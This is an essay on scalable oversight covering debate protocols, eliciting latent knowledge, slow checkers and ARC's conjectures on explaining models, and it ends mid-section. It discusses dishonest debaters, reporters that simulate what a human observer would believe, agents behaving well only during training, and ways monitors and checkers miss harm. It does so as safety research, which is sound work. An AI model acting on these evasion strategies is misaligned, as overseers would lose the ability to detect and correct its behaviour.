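Assuming unlimited computation hides the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so that both sides know one part is false but neither can tell which. Testing whether a number is prime is the standard example. Suppose x is the product of two large random primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the numbers below x into ten intervals and says none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong, but he would have to factor x to pick the right interval in every round. If x has 617 digits, the debate lasts about 617 rounds. Bob can safely pick the lowest interval for roughly the first half of them, because x must have a factor no larger than its square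 root. He has to guess in the rest, and his chance of guessing correctly every time is less than one in 10^300.

The judge could run the fast test here and ignore the debate, but most questions have no such test. For those questions, the honest debater may need far more computation than either the judge or the dishonest debater.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits how much computation the honest debater needs. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps of computation and can win even against an opponent with unlimited compute. The number of human judgements stays constant no matter how long the argument is. For a million steps, log T is about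 20, so the honest debater does about 20 million steps of computation, times some constant.

Alice has to write out an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end, and an unaligned system doesn't. If the unaligned system answers in 1,000 tokens and the full human-checkable argument takes 10 million, then writing the argument takes about 10,000 times the compute of answering, before Bob has read any of it. T log T work may therefore be enormous relative to the unaligned system's compute, even though it is modest relative to the argument.

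Human judgement is also noisy, and the second version of the protocol allows for this with a number K, which measures how far small changes in people's judgements can shift the final answer. The debaters' work then grows as K²T log T and the number of human judgements as K². Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard the case where K stays constant as the most interesting, but even then the constants are large. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, the protocol as written draws about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. The computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, and nobody would run the protocol in this form, but the figure shows that a constant bound doesn't guarantee a practical protocol.

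A later protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), lets the debaters leave most of the argument unwritten. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a human judgement settles the last round. Alice earns a reward only if she gets the direction of Bob's error right, and the reward grows with the size of the error.

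With this change, Alice gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose exactly one of her ten sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which, so Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, for which Bob is off by only 0.1, and if she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. An honest Alice, who knows the answer to every sub-claim, can expose Bob whenever he is wrong, and the rewards increase each round so that her later gains outweigh her earlier losses.

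For a correct argument to win, the proof requires that Alice can answer every sub-claim that comes up and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses. That is safe, but it reduces performance because the system can no longer establish some true claims.

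The compute bound for one debate is q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ / η², up to a constant, where q is the number of sub-claims per step, n the length of the question, d the number of levels and η the error the designers will tolerate. The exponential term arises because Bob has to track all 2^q combinations of true and false sub-claims. The first two factors multiply to 128 when q = 2 and to about 10^10 when q = 10. To guarantee that training rewards correct answers, η also has to shrink roughly as ρ^−d, so the compute grows as ρ^(2d), while the compute for the full tree grows as q^d. By this bound, the protocol needs less compute than the full tree at large d only if ρ² is less than q. A trained estimator might need much less compute than the bound, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

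*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For any function that a circuit of s logic gates can compute, log2(s) + 3 bits are enough, which is about 43 bits for a circuit of a trillion gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, gives the address of one gate whose output he says is wrong, and the judge checks that gate. The judge's time is therefore not an obstacle, but Alice has to write down a trillion values, and the theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

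*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) deals with the debaters' side. Alice again splits her claim into q sub-claims and says which are true. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them, and if it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend only on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. Bob does not have to know which sub-claim is false, so obfuscation gives Alice no advantage.

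Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of them at random. In general, his chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ at each level, where ρ again measures sensitivity, and at least ρ^−d after d levels. Bob can therefore expect to catch a lie after about ρ^d debates, whereas checking the full tree takes q^d judgements. The table compares the two for six levels.

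| What the conclusion rests on at each step | ρ | Leaves of the full tree | Debates needed to catch a lie, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 sub-claims, all of which Alice says are true | about 2 | 9.4 × 10^11 | 64 |
| A majority of 99 sub-claims, 66 of which she says are true | about 4 | 9.4 × 10^11 | 4,096 |
| A majority of 99 sub-claims, 50 of which she says are true | 50 | 9.4 × 10^11 | 1.6 × 10^10 |
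| All of 10 sub-claims | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The saving is large when a conclusion rests on plenty of overlapping evidence, and it disappears when a single mistake would overturn the conclusion. Many arguments that matter for safety are sensitive to single mistakes in this way. A program is secure only if every part of it is, and a proof fails if any step does. Li and colleagues think people should distrust a sensitive argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step. That is reasonable, but rejecting all such arguments would leave some true claims about code with no argument to support them.

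Even the favourable cases take far more compute than an unaligned model that answers in one call. To catch a lie with 95% probability at ρ = 4, Bob needs about 12,300 debates. Each debate has six rounds, and Alice answers 99 sub-claims in each round, so she gives up to 7.3 million answers per question. A developer who uses debate only for training could run one debate per question instead. Honesty would still be Alice's best strategy, but in the worst case a lie would make her lose only one debate in 4,096, which is a weak training signal.

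Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better under the same conditions. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the leaves are separate questions, any method that can only ask the human judge questions must ask on the order of ρ^d of them to be reliable, even with an honest helper and access to the whole tree. They conclude that further progress requires assuming something about human judgement beyond the ability to ask for it.

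### Making a model reason in human concepts

Debate and amplification both assume that the reasons for an answer can be explained in terms people can judge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an ARC report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a case where this may fail. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Its predictor has learned to forecast what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a search finds actions whose predicted video looks good to a person. But the diamond can also seem safe on video because a thief has taken it and put a picture in front of the camera. The predictor may have inferred the theft to forecast the video correctly, while the person watching sees nothing wrong.

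A debate about a game of Go ends in a score that anyone can count. But when the question is whether the diamond was stolen, both sides may end up agreeing on a camera image that doesn't show the answer, because the evidence of theft is inside the predictor.

One way to avoid this would be to make the predictor reason only in concepts that people share, such as doors, thieves and diamonds, so that anyone could look up the diamond's location in its model of the vault. Another would be to let people study the vault, run experiments and learn new concepts, with help from AI assistants, until they understood everything in that model.

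ARC objects that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent only has to reduce the error, while people doing science, even with very good assistants, need hypotheses they can state, test and teach. Gradient descent may therefore find patterns in the data that science could reach only with much more compute. A developer who insisted on human concepts would then have to accept worse predictions or pay for the extra research. If matching the unaligned predictor took 100 times the compute, and compute grew fivefold each year, the developer would be almost three years behind.

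This is a counterexample in ARC's sense. One researcher proposes a method, another describes a situation in which it would fail, and the method has to work there too. Nobody has shown that science would lose to SGD by a factor of 100, or by any particular factor, and people dispute whether a merely possible case should be enough to reject a proposal.

The report therefore looks for a method that leaves the predictor unchanged and adds a readout, which it calls a reporter. The reporter receives the predictor's internal state and a question, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, and gives an answer. It is trained on cases in which people are confident of the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One is a direct translator, which translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The other is a human simulator,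 which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and by definition no reliable human answers exist for those cases.

If training favours reporters that use less compute, the outcome depends on whether the honest reporter or the human simulator uses less. When the predictor already tracks the diamond somewhere in its state, the honest reporter needs almost no compute because it only has to read the result, whereas the human simulator has to redo the person's reasoning from the video. Penalising slow reporters might therefore favour the honest one, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers such a penalty.

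But the predictor may have nothing that corresponds to a diamond. It might track something closer to individual atoms, or use abstractions for which people have no words. A translator would then have to work out from these whether anything in the vault counts as the diamond, which could take more computation as the predictor becomes larger and stranger. The computation needed to simulate a human observer need not grow with the predictor, because the observer stays the same and sees only the video. Suppose the predictor uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP on a scenario, simulating the observer takes 10^13 FLOP, and translating the state takes 10^16 FLOP. The simulator adds 0.5% to the computation for each prediction and the translator adds 500%, so a penalty on computation would select the simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

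A developer who somehow obtained the translator would still have to run it. The search through actions may consider thousands of plans, and each needs a prediction and an honest answer about the diamond. At those figures, the search would take six times as much compute as one that relied on the video.

### A reliable checker that is too slow to run on every action

A compute-intensive translator, a full debate and a large amplification tree are examples of checkers that people could trust but that would use too much compute to run all the time. Suppose such a checker always recognises a harmful action but uses 1,000 times as much compute as the agent needs to choose an action.

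During training, the developer can apply the oversight scheme to a sample of the agent's actions. If judging an action takes 1,000 times as much compute as producing it, judging one action in 10,000 adds 10% to the compute that the agent uses for acting. A slow verdict does little harm if the agent is practising in a simulation or a closed environment, because the developer can still use a result that arrives an hour later to adjust the parameters. The agent can't predict which actions will be checked, so it has an incentive to behave well in all of them.

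Used as a filter, the same checker would have to approve every action before it takes effect, which would add 100,000% to the compute needed to run the agent and delay each action. If the agent needs one second to choose an action and the checker needs 1,000, a task of 200 actions takes more than two days instead of a few minutes. More chips may speed up each check, but the 200 checks cannot run at the same time, because in most tasks the agent has to see the result of one action before it can choose the next. Irving and colleagues make this point about agents that act in the world, and they would hold one debate per action in training and none in use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead keep the doubly-efficient protocol running after training, without human judges, and trust an answer unless the second model finds a flaw. This works as a filter only if the second model uses about as little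 compute as the first.

Using the checker only during training means trusting that the agent will still behave well when its actions aren't checked. A sample of actions gives little evidence of this when failures are rare. If the agent does something harmful once in 10 million actions, a checker that looks at one action in 10,000 will examine a harmful one about once in every 100 billion actions. A filter would stop every harmful action. An agent that can tell training from real use could also behave well only during training, and the checker would not detect this.

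Filters can use less compute, but they are then less reliable. A developer could train a fast model to imitate the slow checker, much as amplification trains a model to imitate the tree. Irving and colleagues propose something similar for human judges, and expect that the imitation can be weaker than the debaters because judging is easier than debating. The fast model will make mistakes that the slow checker would not, and an agent that trains against it may learn to exploit them. A developer could also use a quick screen that passes only suspicious actions to the slow checker. If the screen uses 1% of the agent's compute and flags one action in 10,000, the total overhead is 11%, but any harmful action that the screen misses goes through.

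The slow checker can filter serious actions where these are rare and easy to recognise, such as large payments or changes to a power grid. If one action in 100,000 is serious, checking every serious action adds only 1% to the running cost, and a 17-minute wait before an irreversible step is usually bearable. The checker is much less useful against harm that builds up through many ordinary-looking actions, because the developer does not know in advance which ones to check.

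## The conjecture that explaining a model costs no more than training it

A slow checker takes too much compute to run on every action, and running it on only a sample will almost always miss a rare failure. ARC is instead working on a way to use an explanation of how a model works to calculate how often the model will fail. ARC conjectures that finding the explanation takes about as much compute as training the model. If so, the alignment tax for the explanation would be about 100%.

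### What a developer could do with an explanation

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a simple way to train a model not to cause catastrophes. The developer builds a detector that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not, for example by having a group of AI systems investigate it. One optimisation process then searches for kinds of input that make catastrophic outputs more likely, while another adjusts the model to make them less likely. Both processes require an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe on a given kind of input. The usual method is sampling, which means running the model and the detector on random inputs and counting the catastrophic outputs. If catastrophes are rare, this takes far too many runs.

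Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Suppose also that the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, so that one holding makes the others no more likely. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one case. A developer who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million runs, or 3 million in all, and multiply the results.

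For a model with 10^12 parameters that processes 1,000 tokens per run, 10^18 runs take 2 × 10^33 FLOP, which is 20 million times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Three million runs, a million for each of three conditions, take less than 0.01% of the training compute. The estimate would be rough, because a million runs produce only about one example of each condition. A hundred million runs per condition would reduce the typical error to about 10% for each and still take only 0.6% of the training compute.

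The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If some hidden link made all three hold together once in 10^12 inputs, a catastrophe would be a million times more likely than estimated, and 3 million samples would almost certainly not reveal it. The developer therefore needs an explanation that includes how the parts of the model interact.

ARC does not expect people to read such an explanation. It would be written in a formal language, might be as large as the model and just as hard to understand, and would serve as input to an algorithm that estimates the model's behaviour. Most interpretability research aims instead for partial explanations that people can follow. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano calls ARC's goal relatively unambitious because finding any explanation should be easier than finding a readable one. The explanation must still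 be specific. If a model often predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera, the explanation must separate cases where the model predicts that a person will stand there from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera.

### Why ARC expects explanations to exist

Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of pi, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for any digit to be more common than the others. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the expansion, they would expect to find out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers generalises this into the no-coincidence principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC regards a trained neural network as a coincidence of this kind. It makes far fewer errors than a network with random parameters, so something in its structure should explain why.

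ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are built from gates that can also run backwards. The circuit takes and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 should do so. The chance that none does would be roughly e^−1024, or 10^−445.

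Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, and that a reasonably short text can describe this structure. More exactly, ARC conjectures that there is a fast algorithm, the verifier, that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation and accepts at least one reasonably short explanation for every circuit with the property, but none for 99% of random circuits. "Fast" and "reasonably short" both mean polynomial in the size of the circuit.

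The 1% allowance lets the verifier accept good reasons that fall short of proof. Without it, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever the "yes" answers to a type of question have short proofs, the "no" answers do too. Most complexity theorists think this is false.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They show which networks with random parameters give nearly independent outputs for different inputs. The coincidence they suggest is that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. They argue that if the conjecture is true, that is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and developers should expect to find them inside AI models.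 ARC says a refutation might make it give up its belief that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction.

Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle how much compute it takes to explain a model. An explanation whose length grew as the cube of the model's size would satisfy the conjecture, but for a model with 10^12 parameters it could be 10^36 symbols long. ARC believes that a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size is enough, on the philosophical ground that an object with much more structure than it has room to store would itself be an outrageous coincidence. But even a short explanation that is easy to check can take far too long to find.

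### Searching for the explanation alongside the model

An automatic search needs a way to score explanations. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a score measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. The score, where lower is better, adds the surprise of the coincidences the explanation relies on to the surprise that remains once the explanation is known.

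ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, which without an explanation would be as surprising as 256 heads in a row. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR removes more than half of the surprise. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE.

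| What the explanation contains | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise that remains (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With such a score, finding explanations becomes a well-defined search problem. Christiano's argument about how long the search takes starts with random search. Suppose a developer finds a model by trying random parameter settings until one works, then looks for an explanation in the same way. If describing the explanation takes no more bits than describing the model, there are no more candidate explanations than candidate models, so an exhaustive search for the explanation takes no longer than one for the model. GPT-3 has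 175 billion parameters, so the explanation of one of its behaviours, such as the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile", could also have up to 175 billion parameters.

If many models work, it is safer to compare an explanation's size with the amount of selection that went into the model than with the model's size. Suppose a model takes 40 bits to describe and one setting in 2^30 is good enough, so the selection amounts to 30 bits. Random search then finds a good model after about a billion tries. If only one 40-bit explanation fits that model, finding it takes about a thousand times longer, although it is no larger than the model. ARC similarly suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the optimisation that produced the behaviour. When the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

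Local search is a more realistic way to train large models than trying complete settings at random. It makes small random changes to a model and keeps those that reduce its error. Christiano's argument then has to hold at every step. The change that turns a good explanation of the current model into a good explanation of the next must be no larger than the change to the model itself.

The explanation has to grow during training because finding it all at once afterward could take far more computation. Suppose local search improves a model in 100 steps, and each step takes about 1,000 tries to find a change worth 10 bits. Training then takes about 100,000 tries. If each step also needs a 10-bit change to the explanation, keeping the explanation up to date takes another 100,000. A developer who waits until the end and searches from scratch for a 1,000-bit explanation may have to try up to 2^1000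 candidates, or about 10^301.

SGD makes the comparison harder still because it calculates how to change each parameter instead of guessing, so it finds improvements that random changes might take billions of tries to find. An explanation can improve as quickly as the model only if a similar calculation shows how to change it. Christiano says only that he thinks it "very plausible" that the argument extends to gradient descent if it works for local search. ARC plans to give the explanation adjustable parameters and use gradient descent to reduce its total surprise while the model trains.

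The circuit example suggests how this could go wrong. Its NOT gates form 15 matching pairs. The facts about these pairs add 15 bits to the explanation and remove only slightly more. The first few remove nothing, because a link between the two halves of the circuit reaches the last gate only when every pair along some path is known. A search that added one fact at a time, and only if it immediately lowered the total, would stop at the OR gate with 107 bits and never reach 23. Gradient descent on a large model can get past many such obstacles, but nobody has shown that whenever it can do this for a model, it can also do it for the model's explanation.

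### When the explanation is larger than the rules

The claim that explanations are no larger than models is also false in some cases, and Christiano gives the Game of Life as an example. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which simple rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal after four steps.

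ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes scientists who watch two cells, A and B, without knowing the game's rules. A and B lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each is alive 0.1% of the time. If they were independent, A would be alive and B alive 100 steps later 0.0001% of the time, but the scientists see this 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often. They train a model to predict the readings. It works by filling a grid with random cells, 10% of them alive, and applying the game's rules for 1,000 steps.

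An explanation that treats all cells as independent gives the wrong rate for the pattern. A better explanation includes the glider. The random starting grid contains a glider on course for A and B with a probability of about 0.004% per cell, and the glider takes 100 steps to travel between them if nothing gets in its way. This explanation predicts a rate of about 0.004%, which is still too low but 40 times better than the first estimate. It leaves out gliders that form later.

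A glider is small, but a similar correlation might depend on a much larger pattern. ARC estimates that the rules of the game take perhaps 200 bits to write down, while the pattern behind some correlation could span 250 cells, or about 250 bits at one bit per cell. Searching through every possible pattern would then take up to 2^50 (about 10^15) times as long as searching through every possible set of rules. This ratio has no upper limit, since the rules stay the same size however large the pattern is.

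Christiano restores the bound by also counting the compute the model uses when it runs. A pattern can cause a noticeable correlation only if it appears often enough in the simulation. A search that simulates random cells, using about as much compute as the model does, should therefore find the pattern about as quickly as the model produces it. At 0.004% per cell, it would find a suitable glider about once in every 25,000 cells of random starting grid, without having to guess all five cells or, in the harder case, all 250.

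The search also needs a way to recognise the pattern. Testing every group of cells on the grid against every correlation could take far more compute than the simulation, so the rescue works only if both the search and the test take little compute. It also works only for patterns that turn up while the model runs. A catastrophe with a probability of 10^−18 would never turn up, but its causes might. In the example with three conditions, a search that finds each condition separately could identify how each one arises and combine those explanations.

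The revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the model. Christiano says the bound looks plausible to him and that ARC has not found clear counterexamples. But he considers the search for explanations the main technical risk in ARC's plan, because there is no simple intuition for why it should be tractable.

Christiano also compares the conjecture with an assumption behind most alignment work, that a model given perfect labels can feasibly learn to tell actions that keep people safe from actions that only fool the cameras. Even with those labels, the training might take too much compute, in which case no overseer could learn the difference, with or without explanations. He knows of no strong argument that explaining a model or learning this distinction is always tractable, and no compelling example in which either is intractable. He expects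 that an argument showing the distinction is always tractable to learn would probably help with the question of explaining models.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's later work gives the explanation a definite job. Instead of asking whether a text explains a model in some general sense, it asks whether the text lets an algorithm predict the model's average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling with the same compute. ARC calls the claim that this is always possible the matching sampling principle. It uses these symbols:

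| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | The architecture, meaning the layout of the network without its parameters |
| θ | The parameters |
| x | A random input |
| M_θ(x) | The number that the network with parameters θ gives for x (for catastrophes, 1 if the detector reports one and 0 if not) |
| π | The explanation |
| G | The estimator, an algorithm that predicts the average of M_θ(x) |
| ε | The tolerance, which sets how accurate the estimate must be |

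Here |π| is the size of the explanation, |θ| is the size of the parameters, and Time(M_θ) is the compute for one forward pass. O(...) means at most some fixed multiple of the quantity in brackets.

Sampling runs the model on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the results. The expected squared error is then ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs, and if the model outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the average is typically off by 0.005. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that beats this baseline for MLPs, a simple kind of layered network, when the layers are wide and the parameters are random.

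ARC's first attempt at the principle is that every architecture M has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π with |π| ≤ O(|θ|), such that for every ε > 0:

- G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ) / ε²).
- The squared error, (G(θ, π, ε) − mean_x[M_θ(x)])², is at most ε² × var_x[M_θ(x)].
- G is mechanistic, which means roughly that it deduces its estimate from the model's structure.

The attempt has a loophole. The average is a single number, so π can simply contain it, and G can copy it out without any knowledge of the model's structure. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input c, called the context. In a language model, c might be the beginning of a document and x the random choices that determine the rest. The explanation has to be fixed first. Then someone draws c at random, and G has to estimate the average output for that particular context. The second condition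 becomes:

mean_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − mean_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × mean_c[var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

If c has 100 bits, there are about 10^30 contexts. An explanation with room for 10^12 numbers could list the answers for fewer than one context in 10^18, so for the rest it has to contain something more general about how the model works. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over c. A context could itself be a program for the model to run, and π cannot depend on c, so accuracy for every context would require G to predict arbitrary programs without an explanation specific to each one.

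The principle covers every architecture, including one that treats θ as a computer program and runs it for up to a million steps. An estimator that worked for this architecture could be adapted to all the others. ARC's claim is therefore about computation in general, and is much broader than a developer would need for language models.

### Why knowing the structure should be enough

Random samples are probably representative whatever the model is like, an advantage that is hard to match. ARC thinks an estimator can keep up with sampling because of the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, while a simple calculation predicts 50%. With 2^100 possible inputs, the difference is far too large to be chance, so the principle implies that there is a reason for it. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs, and an estimator can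 detect it if π contains the reason.

One possible reason is that different gates share inputs. For example, a circuit might output 1 only when "x1 and x2" and "x2 and x3" are both true. Treating the two parts as independent gives an average output of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because both parts need x2. An explanation that includes the shared input corrects the estimate without any runs of the circuit.

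Another possibility is that only the first 10 input bits affect the output, and by luck 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then needs only the fact that the other 90 bits do not matter. The estimator can run the model on all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the compute that sampling needs.

With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would test half the combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. Its typical error would be about 0.011, against 0.022 for sampling. The improvement is modest because nothing remains to be explained about the untested combinations. The principle requires only that an estimator match sampling because some cases leave so little room for improvement. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling for all possible parameters to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which are highly structured.

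That expectation matters a lot, because the principle alone gives no useful guarantee about rare catastrophes. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18 and the estimator may use as much compute as a million runs, so ε² = 10^−6. The bound then allows a squared error of about 10^−6 × 10^−18 = 10^−24. An estimator that always answered zero would have a squared error of 10^−36, well within the bound. In general, answering zero meets the bound whenever the probability is below about ε². An estimator therefore has to beat the bound by a wide margin to help with the problem that motivated the principle.

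The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Without the requirement that G be mechanistic, the principle would be trivially true, because G could ignore π and sample. ARC's informal rule is that the estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a simple calculation predicts an average of 0, and the estimator then finds that the model outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2^n, where 2^n is the number of possible inputs, because it keeps the predicted average of 0 for the inputs it has not examined. If the model always outputs 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why in order to give the right answer. The estimator may choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it does not generalise from them.

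The rule is meant to protect against a model that behaves well whenever someone is likely to be watching. Until someone defines "mechanistic", nobody can fully prove or refute the principle. Researchers can still test it in particular cases, where they usually agree on whether an algorithm is mechanistic. ARC says its own views on this are firm enough to guide its work.

### Training and explaining together

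The principle so far says only that a suitable explanation exists. A developer also has to find it. The version that ARC calls "train and explain" therefore adds two algorithms. The training algorithm T takes a random seed s, which fixes the initial parameters and the choice of training examples, and produces the parameters θ = T(s). The explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and produces the explanation π = E(s). For every T there must be an E with

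Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

The estimator must meet the same conditions as before, with its error averaged over seeds as well as contexts. Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training and add to the explanation as SGD adds structure to the model. The earlier version is the special case in which T and E both have unlimited compute. The limit on |π| matters here too, because the plan involves adjusting π by gradient descent, and each step takes longer if π is much larger than θ.

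Following the training run gives E information that the finished parameters may not reveal. Suppose T draws a thousand random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average is higher than the network's structure would suggest, only because T selected it for being high. E can record this in π, and the estimator uses the claim without being able to check it. ARC accepts this because E comes with its own guarantee of accuracy, on average over the seeds. Requiring claims that could be checked would multiply the estimator's running time by up to |θ|, or 10^12 for a model with that many parameters, and ARC doubts that this would be feasible in practice.

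What E should write down is less clear. One idea is to compress θ, since structure that changes a model's average behaviour should also make the model easier to describe. In ARC's example, a short program describes AlphaZero completely, because the rules of its games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its parameters. But recovering the parameters from that program means repeating the whole training run, which would take an estimator too long. A useful explanation might therefore consist of several programs, each longer than the last and faster to run. ARC considers these ideas half-baked and does not know whether E could find such a compression in the time T takes to find the model.

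If E takes as long as T, the alignment tax is 100%, which ARC calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". Developers may not accept it, since it would set them back about five months if compute grows fivefold a year. A tax that stays at 100% as models grow meets the constant-overhead bound, but it exceeds a 10% limit and fails Christiano's criterion that the tax should shrink.

O(Time(T)) allows any fixed multiple of the training compute, so the formula does not limit the overhead to 100%. If E took ten times as long as T, the total would be 11 times the benchmark's compute and the delay about 18 months. If it took 1,000 times as long, the delay would be more than four years. Both cases would satisfy the conjecture. The length of π is also bounded only up to a fixed multiple, so an explanation could have 100 parameters for each parameter of the model, and updating it at every step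 of training could easily take 100 times the compute.

The figure also excludes the compute needed to run the estimator. Suppose a developer trains the model with 10^12 parameters in a million steps and estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each step. With ε = 0.01 and a hidden multiple of 1, each estimate takes as much compute as 10,000 runs of the model, or 2 × 10^19 FLOP. A million estimates add 20% to a training run of 10^26 FLOP. With ε = 0.001, they take 20 times as much compute as the training run. The developer could make estimates less often, or hope that a good explanation allows accurate estimates in much less time than the principle permits.

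## Why explaining a model can be harder than training it

SGD can improve a model without anyone knowing why the improvement works. Each step lowers the error on a batch of examples, and further examples show whether it helped. An explanation has to include the reason, in a form that an algorithm can use to calculate what the model will do. Christiano gives an example in *returning to arc*. We can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves maths problems from a simple distribution by generating some and counting its correct answers, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

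Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His evidence comes from the history of mathematics, where people have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting regularities by hand. If simulated billiard balls gather at one end of the table, or a search method expected to solve 1% of puzzles solves 99%, someone eventually works out why. This is good evidence that explanations exist, but weaker evidence about how much work it takes to find them, since some came long after the discovery.

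David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he had come to doubt its plans. In 2025 he described the team's trouble with the conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every size divisible by four. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the columns. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but the team could not find a simple argument for it. ARC's principle implies that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason why it is true.

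### Telling two causes of one output apart

An explanation helps an overseer only if it distinguishes good causes of an output from bad ones, such as a real diamond from a picture of one held in front of the camera. In 2022 Christiano looked for a case where nobody could distinguish them, and his best candidate was a test for prime numbers.

To apply the Fermat test to a number n, choose a smaller number a, called the base, and find the remainder when a^n is divided by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a, so any other result proves n is not prime. The test is fast even for numbers with thousands of digits, because repeated squaring computes a^n in few steps.

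Some numbers pass without being prime. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes with base 2. Since 2^10 = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, 2^10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. Therefore 2^340, which is (2^10)^34, also leaves 1, and 2^341 leaves 2. But 341 fails with base 3, because 3^341 leaves 168 instead of 3.

Trying more bases does not always help, because some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass in every base. They pass because of a coincidence among their factors. For 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, the coincidence is that 3 − 1, 11 − 1 and 17 − 1 all divide 561 − 1.

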